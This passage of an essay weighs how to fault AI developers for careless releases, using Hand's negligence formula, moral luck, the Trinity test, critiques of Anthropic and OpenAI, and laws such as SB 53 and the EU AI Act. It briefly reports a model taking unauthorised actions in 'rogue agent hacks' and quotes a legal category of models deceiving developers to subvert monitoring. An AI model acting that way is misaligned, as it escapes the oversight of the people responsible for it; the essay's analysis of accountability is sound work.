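A developer may fail to find out how dangerous its model is. It has failed in this way if nobody at the company could have given a reasoned estimate of the danger on the day of release. The skipped test is a plain example, but a developer that starts an inquiry and leaves it unfinished is harder to judge. Häggström quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Many honest scientific reports end with a call for more research, so the sentence alone proves nothing. A judge should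 check whether the developer did the research before it released a stronger model.

A developer may also run tests and then give the results no weight. In this case, the managers cannot name any result that would have changed their decision. If they set the launch date before the results came in and would have kept it regardless, the tests made no difference to anyone's safety.

Sometimes managers agree that a finding calls for a precaution and then fail to take it. This shows in documents that accept the need for a precaution but give nobody the money, staff or deadline to carry it out. Anthropic, by contrast, did act on a finding in the summer of 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.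 This doesn't settle whether the pause was long enough, but the company did give up weeks of training because of what it had learned.

A developer can also be at fault for breaking its own stated safeguards. Many developers publish a safety framework that explains how they will assess severe risks and what they will do when those risks reach specified levels. One can detect a breach by comparing what the developer did on a given day with the rule in force that day. Even if the framework is voluntary, it records what the developer thought reasonable care required before a deadline gave it a reason to think otherwise. Other people may also have relied on the framework.

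Developers can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that developers across the industry were doing this. Developers ought to revise bad rules, but a change looks suspicious when it comes shortly before the old rule would have blocked a release and the developer offers no new evidence about the danger. Vague pledges are a different problem because it is hard to show that a developer has broken one. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, quotes Anthropic's promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nobody could prove Anthropic had broken that promise without first agreeing on what counts as tension.

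Finally, a developer may hide that it takes less care than it claims. The sign is two descriptions of the same risk, written at about the same time for different readers, that cannot both be honest. A developer may have good reason to keep some details confidential, such as instructions for attacking its own systems, but it can still admit that a weakness exists. Hiding a lack of care is usually the most deliberate of the five faults, and it also stops regulators and users from protecting themselves against the other four.

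### How much care was due

A developer that omits a precaution is at fault only if the precaution was worth taking. The best-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly to blame for the losses. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If a precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

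Suppose a disaster would cost $2 billion. The careless developer in the earlier example could spend $5 million on tests that lower the probability of disaster from 1 in 100 to the careful developer's 1 in 10,000. That reduction of 0.0099, multiplied by $2 billion, is worth $19.8 million, so the developer ought to run the tests. Eliminating the remaining risk would be worth only $200,000, so the developer could reasonably decline to spend another $5 million on it. The formula therefore doesn't require every possible precaution.

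Hand's formula leaves out who bears the loss. The owner in Hand's case had lost its own barge, whereas a developer that skips a test keeps the savings and leaves most of the danger to other people. The formula gives the same answer whether the $2 billion loss falls on shareholders who accepted the gamble or on strangers who gain nothing from the model. It works better as a minimum standard. A developer that fails it has been careless, but one that passes may still owe an explanation to the people it endangered.

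It also requires a figure for the probability, which nobody may have. A developer can instead calculate the break-even probability, at which the precaution is just worth its cost. In the example, that is $5 million ÷ $2 billion, or 1 in 400. The developer can then justify declining the tests only if it has good reason to believe they would lower the risk by less than that. Suppose one engineer thinks the tests would lower the risk by 1 in 50 and another thinks 1 in 50,000. Averaging the two estimates gives a reduction of about 1 in 100, four times the break-even figure. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a reason to run the tests, although developers sometimes treat it as a reason to wait for proof of danger.

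For extinction, the break-even figure is tiny. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, a $5 million precaution pays for itself by lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 16 billion. Nobody could show that a precaution achieves less than that. The calculation gives some support to cheap precautions that might plausibly help, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop adding them.

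### Luck and blame

If two developers skipped the same test for the same bad reason, and one's model killed ten people while the other's killed nobody, most of us would blame the first developer more. We would do so even though both developers' managers had acted the same way. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this moral luck in a 1976 paper, and Thomas Nagel replied in an essay also called "Moral Luck".

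Nagel describes a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. The driver kills people if they are walking there and has merely driven recklessly if it is empty, but he can't control whether anyone is there. We believe people deserve blame only for what they can control, but we also believe the driver who kills has done something much worse. Nagel did not think we could simply drop the second belief. Luck also affects our characters and the situations we face, so if we ignored everything that depends on luck, we would have almost nothing left to judge.

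The philosopher Michael Zimmerman offers a way to reconcile much of this by arguing that the unlucky driver is responsible for more things than the lucky one but is not more to blame. On this view, the unlucky developer is responsible for ten deaths and owes the families compensation. Its managers should also feel what Williams called agent-regret, the particular pain of having caused a harm, which he thought even a blameless lorry driver would feel after running over a child. But the two developers showed the same disregard for other people's lives, so someone assessing how they made their decisions should criticise them equally.

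A death can justify changing the verdict when it reveals something new, such as a larger danger than the company's documents suggested. But once a judge knows what each developer knew and did, the death gives no further reason to think worse of one decision than the other.

Compensation is different, because it depends on injury. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that an AI company should answer for the damage it does if it has failed to take "reasonable care". Under that principle, if two developers are equally careless, only the one that causes damage pays. That is a sensible rule for deciding who should bear a loss, but a company could follow it and never have to explain a careless release that hurt nobody.

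Williams also argued that some gambles can be justified only afterwards. In his example, based loosely on the painter Paul Gauguin, a man abandons his family to paint in Tahiti, and only success could justify his choice. Williams allowed that even if the man succeeded, his family might have a just complaint. Amodei makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he claims that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy". If he means the times the company gave up revenue for safety, which he mentions next, the record is evidence about how it makes decisions. If he means that no catastrophe has happened, the record is about as informative as the ten clean releases.

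On Darwall's view, anyone, as a member of the moral community, has the standing to blame a developer that hurt no one, though some people can lose that standing through hypocrisy. A careless developer that has been lucky is badly placed to condemn a careless one that has been unlucky. But its hypocrisy doesn't make the accusation false, so an auditor checking whether the accusation is true can use evidence from any critic.

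### The Trinity test

In July 1945 Manhattan Project scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. Häggström recounts that some of them had worried the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely, but because so much was at stake, the physicists Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Edward Teller looked into it further. They concluded in a report that ignition was indeed very unlikely, but in the last sentence they wrote that the argument was complex and had little experimental support, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

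The atmosphere did not ignite, and we now know that it couldn't have. The danger existed only relative to what people knew in 1945, like the danger to Adam from Beth's blank cartridge. Häggström points out that those in charge went ahead without knowing that ignition was impossible.

The dates complicate his account. The report is from 1946, the year after the test, so we can't infer from its last sentence what the project's leaders had read in July 1945. But it shows that physicists who had studied the question closely still thought a year later that it needed more work, so the leaders can hardly have had a more complete answer before the test.

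Unlike the developer in the skipped test, the Manhattan Project scientists had tried to find out whether disaster was possible, and they had an argument from physics that made it look very unlikely. To judge whether they weighed that result properly, we would need to know what probability of disaster would have made them call off the test, and what harm a few months' delay for further work would have done. A delay might have prolonged the war with Japan. But Germany had surrendered in May, so the fear of a German bomb, one of the original reasons for haste, no longer applied.

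On this evidence, the decision looks much better than reckless, but still not good enough when everyone alive could have died. One could reply that a sound physical argument can leave a wide margin of safety even when the people who made it would like more data. That could be right, but it depends on the quality of the argument in 1945, and the fact that the atmosphere did not ignite adds no support.

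### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model. He had done similar work at OpenAI, and he wrote of the two that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he criticised them for different things. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". He was in effect accusing OpenAI of not weighing the danger and Anthropic of not acting on it. The accusation against Anthropic is in one way graver, because failing to act on a known danger is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

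According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. This second objection would hold even if the companies were very careful, and it resembles one that the residents of Chandler could make about self-driving cars.

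The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeats a report that Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, so he had not had long to observe it from the inside. It also quotes Coxon's claim that executives "express fear privately" while choosing sensible-sounding words for the press. Coxon is accusing them of hiding the difference between what they say in private and in public.

Longer-serving colleagues then supported much of what he had written about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, wrote in a personal capacity that employees are more concerned the more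 senior they are. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

After these replies, Anthropic could hardly claim that it didn't know people there took the danger seriously. The replies do not prove that it acted carelessly, because someone can knowingly accept a grave risk for a good enough reason. Hubinger's 10% can't be used in Hand's formula either, because it is his personal estimate for AI as a whole, not for what one company or one release adds. But although Anthropic is trying its best, it still needs a reason for taking the risk, just as a surgeon doing her best needs a reason to perform an operation that nobody knows how to do safely.

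A broader attack came on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself and then racing to build it first, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

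The single-paragraph statement offers no evidence, so readers must check its accusations separately. They could compare successive versions of the pledges to see whether Anthropic had weakened them, and read the announcements made at the time to see whether it did so quietly. The accusation about safety branding is harder to assess. A company whose leading researchers talk openly about human extinction isn't concealing that danger, but it could still mislead people about how well its safeguards address it.

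R. Jay Wallace, one of the signatories, holds that the duties we owe one another always give someone a claim. If he regards Anthropic's recklessness as a breach of such a duty, his theory implies that it wronged somebody. Other signatories can agree that Anthropic was reckless without believing that it wronged anyone. Public criticism can succeed without settling who, if anyone, was wronged.

"Not a safe AI company" also leaves open whether other companies are safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement about Anthropic. These positions are consistent, because a company can be more careful than some of its rivals without being careful enough.

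### Whether less careful rivals justify the risk

The usual defence is that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would lead. In his November essay, Amodei argues for a subtler version, that Anthropic makes competitors copy its good practices by succeeding with them, so the total risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

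In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley puts numbers on the simpler version. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when some other company does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

This justification assumes that Anthropic will lead if it stays in the race. If it has only a one-in-three chance of leading, the probability of disaster when it stays is ⅓ × 20% + ⅔ × 40%, or 33.3%, compared with 40% when it leaves. Staying still helps, but only by 6.7 percentage points. If its presence makes everyone hurry and this adds more than 6.7 points to the risk, leaving would be better. If its example instead lowers the risk from rivals from 40% to 35%, staying brings the total down to 30%. The argument depends on these indirect effects, and nobody has measured them well.

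There are reasons to take the harmful effect seriously. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which loosening safety commitments speeds up development, which gives companies reason to loosen them further. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei also admits, and that the example is worth less if even the best current practice is inadequate.

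Another problem is that rival companies can all make this argument. Häggström notes that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. If each of the four believes it is the most careful, at least three are wrong. A company should therefore doubt its own confidence on this point and look for outside evidence.

If the facts did support the argument, it would be a serious justification. Everybody would face less danger with the company in the race than without it, so the company could defend its choice to each person separately, much as Frick defends Vaccine 2. People could still object that nobody asked them. The argument would also justify only staying in the race, not every decision to drop a precaution along the way. To excuse skipping the test, the company would have to show that running it would have meant losing the lead, or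 something nearly as important.

Anthropic's conduct in November bears on how much delay a leading company can accept. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety-related work. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

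The delay is evidence a judge should want because the company acted before anything went wrong. It also makes it harder for Anthropic to say that competition rules out precautions lasting a few days. But another commenter below StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Plans and computing schedules from before the announcement could answer that. The delay also can't show that the company was careful enough with its earlier models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

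Even if the argument fails as a justification, it might serve as an excuse. Justifying an act means showing that it was right, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong and explaining why the agent deserves less blame. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excuse. Fear of losing customers or investors is a far weaker one, and the people who run AI companies chose to enter the race. Häggström stresses that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. He compares developers that reason "someone else will do it anyway" with players who always betray their partners in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does.

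Competitive pressure may still reduce a company's blame somewhat if the company does what it can to relieve that pressure. Amodei has asked for laws that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. The November signatories call Anthropic's lobbying self-serving, and if they are right, the excuse is weaker. Anthropic's records would help show whether it relied on the argument at all. A company that relied on it would have written down, before the release, which rival it feared, how close that rival was and what it would lose by delaying. If the company first made the argument after a journalist called, the argument probably played no part in the decision.

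### Telling a slip from carelessness

Someone may object that judging developers by their process punishes them for paperwork errors. Every large organisation loses forms and misses internal deadlines, so an auditor who looks for faults will find some. If all of these count as irresponsible, companies will spend their effort on keeping their files tidy.

The objection is right about some lapses. We can identify them by supposing that the missing step would have revealed the worst problem it realistically could. The lapse was a slip if someone able to stop the release would still have learned of the problem in time, by a route the developer had planned. Otherwise, it was carelessness.

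Suppose a safety manager reads the test results, briefs the executives before the release, and signs the approval form two days late. The late signature is a slip, because bad results would still have reached the executives. Another manager signs on time without opening the results. Her paperwork is in order, but her company has been careless, because even the worst possible result would have changed nothing. The chance that an engineer would have mentioned the results over lunch doesn't excuse the company, because it had not planned for that.

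A judge should apply the test to each lapse surrounding a release and to all of them together. If a developer misses three checks, each lapse may look harmless when judged alone, because the other two checks would seem to have caught the problem, but the developer had no working check at all. A judge should also consider the direction of mistakes. If ten independent errors in estimating a risk were honest and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten would understate it is 1 in 1,024.

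Process standards may also suit some kinds of developer better than others. Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models, complained to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises such companies, because their customers decide how to deploy a model and can build in their own controls. A judge can allow for this by asking whether anyone, not only the developer, carries out a necessary check. But a developer that leaves a check to its customers needs some reason to believe they will do it, and it cannot take back published weights if they don't.

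## How the law faults conduct that has no victim

Only a court or a public agency can make a careless developer pay. Whether a court can do so when nobody is hurt depends partly on whom carelessness wrongs. New York's highest court split on that question in 1928.

### The parcel of fireworks

Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket and was standing on a Long Island Railroad platform when two men ran to catch a different train. One of them jumped aboard with a parcel and seemed about to fall. A guard on the train reached out to help him, another pushed him from behind, and the parcel dropped onto the rails. The parcel, about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which struck and injured her. She won $6,000 at trial, according to the encyclopedia entry *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (2018).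 The New York Court of Appeals dismissed her claim by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co* (1928).

Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel by endangering his property. But nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to a woman standing many feet away, so they had not been negligent toward her. Cardozo wrote that a plaintiff must show "a wrong" to herself, and that it isn't enough for the defendant to have wronged somebody else or to have done something "unsocial" that wronged no one. On this view, negligence breaches a directed duty. Cardozo thought that letting people sue over wrongs to others would ignore the difference between tort, the law of private wrongs, and crime.

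Judge William Andrews, dissenting, argued that everyone owes "the world at large" a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. In his view, someone who speeds recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether he hits an oncoming car or misses it by an inch, and he wrongs the public as well as the people nearby. Anyone his carelessness injures may sue, even if nobody could have foreseen harm to that person. Andrews's only limit was that the carelessness must be the "proximate" cause of the injury, and he admitted that courts draw that line as a matter of "practical politics".

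Andrews's opinion would not help the people exposed by the developer that skipped the test to recover damages, even though it seems to support faulting the developer, because Andrews too required an injury before anyone could claim them. Cardozo's opinion is less unfavorable to them than it looks. He held that a risk which a reasonable person would notice creates a duty to everyone within its range, and a developer that had worked out the odds would have noticed the risk to its users. If a user had died, her family would have had a much easier case before Cardozo than Palsgraf did, but users who escaped injury would have lost before either judge.

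Private suits take this form because they are mainly meant to make the person who caused a loss bear it. Without a loss, a court cannot measure the award. Some American states, including Wisconsin, prefer Andrews's broader account of the duty, but a negligence claim there still requires an injury. The Jacques could win their trespass case without any damage to their field because the firm had crossed it deliberately. Cardozo also treated deliberate invasions separately, and negligence law has no equivalent of the $1 award.

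The threat of private suits may make developers careful, but it deters them least when the possible disaster is largest. In the case of the skipped test, if the risks to each person were independent and a court awarded $10 million for each death, the developer could expect to pay $100 million, and it would be foolish not to spend $5 million on the test. This assumes that the families could trace the deaths to the model, which may be hard, and that the developer could pay. If the danger was instead a single event with one chance in ten million of killing everyone exposed, a company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than that, however many people died. Its expected liability would be only $100,000, a fiftieth of the price of the test.

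### Who could sue TransUnion

A legislature might try to solve this by letting people sue without proving a loss. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) limits Congress's power to do that. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. In 2011 a car dealership in Dublin, California, refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report carried one of these alerts.

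Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. Federal law requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful breach without proving their losses. The jury awarded more than $60 million, including punitive damages, and an appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of these people could sue over the careless procedures. TransUnion had sent their misleading reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered, which the Court considered close enough to the harm of defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but they had not shown that anyone outside the company received it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a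 desk drawer. The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in every case, and the two groups differed in whether a business had asked for the report.

The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion had exposed them to a risk. Kavanaugh answered with the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She has no grounds for a lawsuit. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a court to stop the conduct before it does harm, but a risk that never led to harm does not by itself entitle her to damages. The Court left open whether distress at learning of a risk might count as an injury. For the people exposed by the skipped test, an order against the release would have been the only realistic remedy. To get one, they would have had to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that one chance in ten million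 was substantial.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, relied on a distinction much like the one between directed and undirected duties. He argued that when the United States was founded, someone suing over a duty owed to him personally had to show only that it was breached, while someone suing over a duty owed to the community also had to show damage. In his view, TransUnion owed each consumer a duty to handle that consumer's file with care, so all 8,185 should have been able to sue. The majority replied that Congress could then turn any public interest into a private right. For example, it could give every American a right to clean air and let each collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country.

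Thomas's argument is persuasive about credit files, each of which concerns one person. The majority's worry is more persuasive for a safety test that protects 100 million people at once, because a legislature that described the test as 100 million separate duties would be doing so mainly to create plaintiffs. The decision governs only federal courts. *Standing and Privacy Harms* points out that state courts have less restrictive rules, but adds that federal thinking about standing tends to influence them. In the federal system, the U.S. Supreme Court leaves enforcement of duties like these to the executive branch, on the grounds that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public.

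### Crimes of endangerment

Criminal law has never required an injured plaintiff, because the state brings the case. In many American states, a person commits reckless endangerment by consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk to someone else's life or safety, whether or not anyone is hurt. New York makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly create a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person. It becomes a felony if the conduct creates a grave risk of death and shows depraved indifference to human life. The housemate who played Russian roulette could be guilty even though the sleeper was not hurt and did not wake.

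The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, goes slightly further by covering conduct that "may place" another person in danger. It also presumes danger whenever someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he believed it was unloaded. Someone like Beth, whose cartridge turned out to be a blank, is easier to convict under this wording than under a law that requires a real risk.

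These offences fit the skipped test badly. They don't cover managers who were merely negligent, and a manager who knew the odds might reply that one chance in ten million is not a substantial risk to anybody. A prosecutor could answer that, if the risks were independent, somebody was almost certain to die, and that the law doesn't require her to say who. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to add up risks under a statute written with guns and cars in mind. If all the danger came from one shared event, the prosecutor couldn't make this argument, because the chance that anyone would die was only one in ten million.

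### The Science Museum's cooling towers

British safety law is better suited to a careless organisation. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ are not "exposed to risks to their health or safety". Breach is a crime, and the prosecution need not prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger.

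By November 1989, the Science Museum in London faced charges under the Act after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a serious form of pneumonia, in its cooling towers. Nobody was known to have caught the disease from them, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld its conviction in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court held that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger, and that requiring actual danger would have caused the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of it. The court also reasoned that inspectors' powers to order improvements and stop dangerous work would be of little use if they had to wait until the danger was beyond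 doubt.

A later case shows how little the prosecution has to prove. In 2006 a nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button. The gap narrowed as the gates opened, and they crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case against the small company that had installed the electrical components, partly because he thought the company could not have foreseen the risk. The Court of Appeal, in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), held that the judge had applied the wrong test. The prosecution had to prove only that the company had exposed people to a risk that was neither trivial nor fanciful, not that it should have foreseen the risk or even that it had caused the accident.

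Once the prosecution has done this, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have generally asked whether a precaution would have cost grossly more than the risk justified. This standard favours safety more than Learned Hand's formula does. Skipping the test fails both standards, because on the earlier figures the test would have cost a twentieth of the expected harm.

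Even under this Act, an organisation is harder to prosecute if nobody is hurt. The Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hope, who had explained in a House of Lords case the year before that when an accident has happened "the facts will speak for themselves". When none has happened, the prosecution must identify the risk and prove how the employer failed to guard against it. A prosecutor who charged an AI developer over a release that happened to hurt nobody would therefore need to know what the model could do and which tests the developer had not run. The developer could also argue that a risk of one in ten million is trivial. The courts leave that question to juries, who have not had to decide whether such a risk is still trivial when 100 million people bear it.

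Luck affects the sentence too. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, states that "The offence is in creating a risk of harm." Judges therefore first consider how serious the possible harm was and how likely it was. In a paper on a draft of the guideline, the Council explained that actual harm should then make the offence more serious. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *new sentencing guidelines for health and safety offences*, fines can reach £10 million, and the starting point for the worst offence by a company with a turnover of £50 million or more is £4 million. Two equally careless companies are thus both guilty, but the one whose carelessness happens to cause harm pays a larger fine. Zimmerman could accept the difference if the extra money reflected responsibility for a death, but not if it expressed greater blame.

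Section 3 covers any employer's undertaking, so it could in principle apply to an AI company in Britain. But Parliament wrote it with workplaces in mind, and it contains no rules for testing models. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have written laws specifically for AI developers.

### What California requires before anyone is hurt

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor in 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

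SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses what it finds when deciding whether to release a model, protects the model's weights from theft and responds to incidents. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how it assessed the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large ones to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

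A developer can break every one of these rules without hurting anybody. Two of the process failures described earlier, breaking one's own safeguards and hiding a lack of care, are now unlawful in California for the largest developers, at least where catastrophic risk is concerned. The other failures are mostly unlawful only if the developer's framework rules them out. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill sets no standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Skipping a test is therefore unlawful if the developer promised to run it but may be lawful otherwise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises few and vague.

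Developers may also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This would expose a company that weakened a rule just before a release, but the public might not read the justification until after the model was out.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much more. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. If the skipped test concerned bad advice that would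 kill ten users in ten separate incidents, the risk falls outside the definition. If the test concerned an epidemic that might kill all 100 million people, the harm is large enough, but the developer could still dispute whether a one-in-ten-million chance is "material".

### When California requires an incident report

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature lists four kinds:

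1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results;
3. a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

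Only the fourth kind on this list can happen without harm, so it is the natural one to check when nobody has died or been injured, as in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model but have not yet injured anyone with them, the developer has no duty under this list to report the theft.

A shorter deadline applies when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. But this rule too applies only to critical safety incidents, and in most cases an event counts as one only if someone has already been hurt. Read literally, the rule therefore seldom requires a warning before the first injury.

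The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the harm requirement among the amendments made to answer the bill's opponents. This amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower definition leaves out most near misses, which regulators could learn from, though it also spares the state many reports about minor faults.

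A large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. The section on penalties doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York has followed California with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

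Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It gives developers less time to report an incident than California does and sets higher penalties for repeated violations.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes more duties directly. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the models secure, report serious incidents and evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations,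 a tenth of California's figure.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations in training and over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for frontier developers | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | Without undue delay |
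| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The AI Act comes closest to making the skipped test itself unlawful. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, whether or not the provider promised to, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks this duty intentionally or negligently. One could still dispute whether this particular test was necessary. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is more like California's, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules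 that protect fundamental rights also count.

### Why the money goes to the state

Under all these laws, the penalty goes to a public authority and the people who were at risk receive nothing. This suits a breach with no victim, because compensation is meant to replace what somebody has lost. A court awarding it for a harmless release would have to invent both the loss and its size. On the earlier figures, it could award each person $1 for the risk, or $100 million in all. But the developer could then pay twice for the same danger. If people later died from the release, their families would also be entitled to compensation, averaging another $100 million if the risks were independent.

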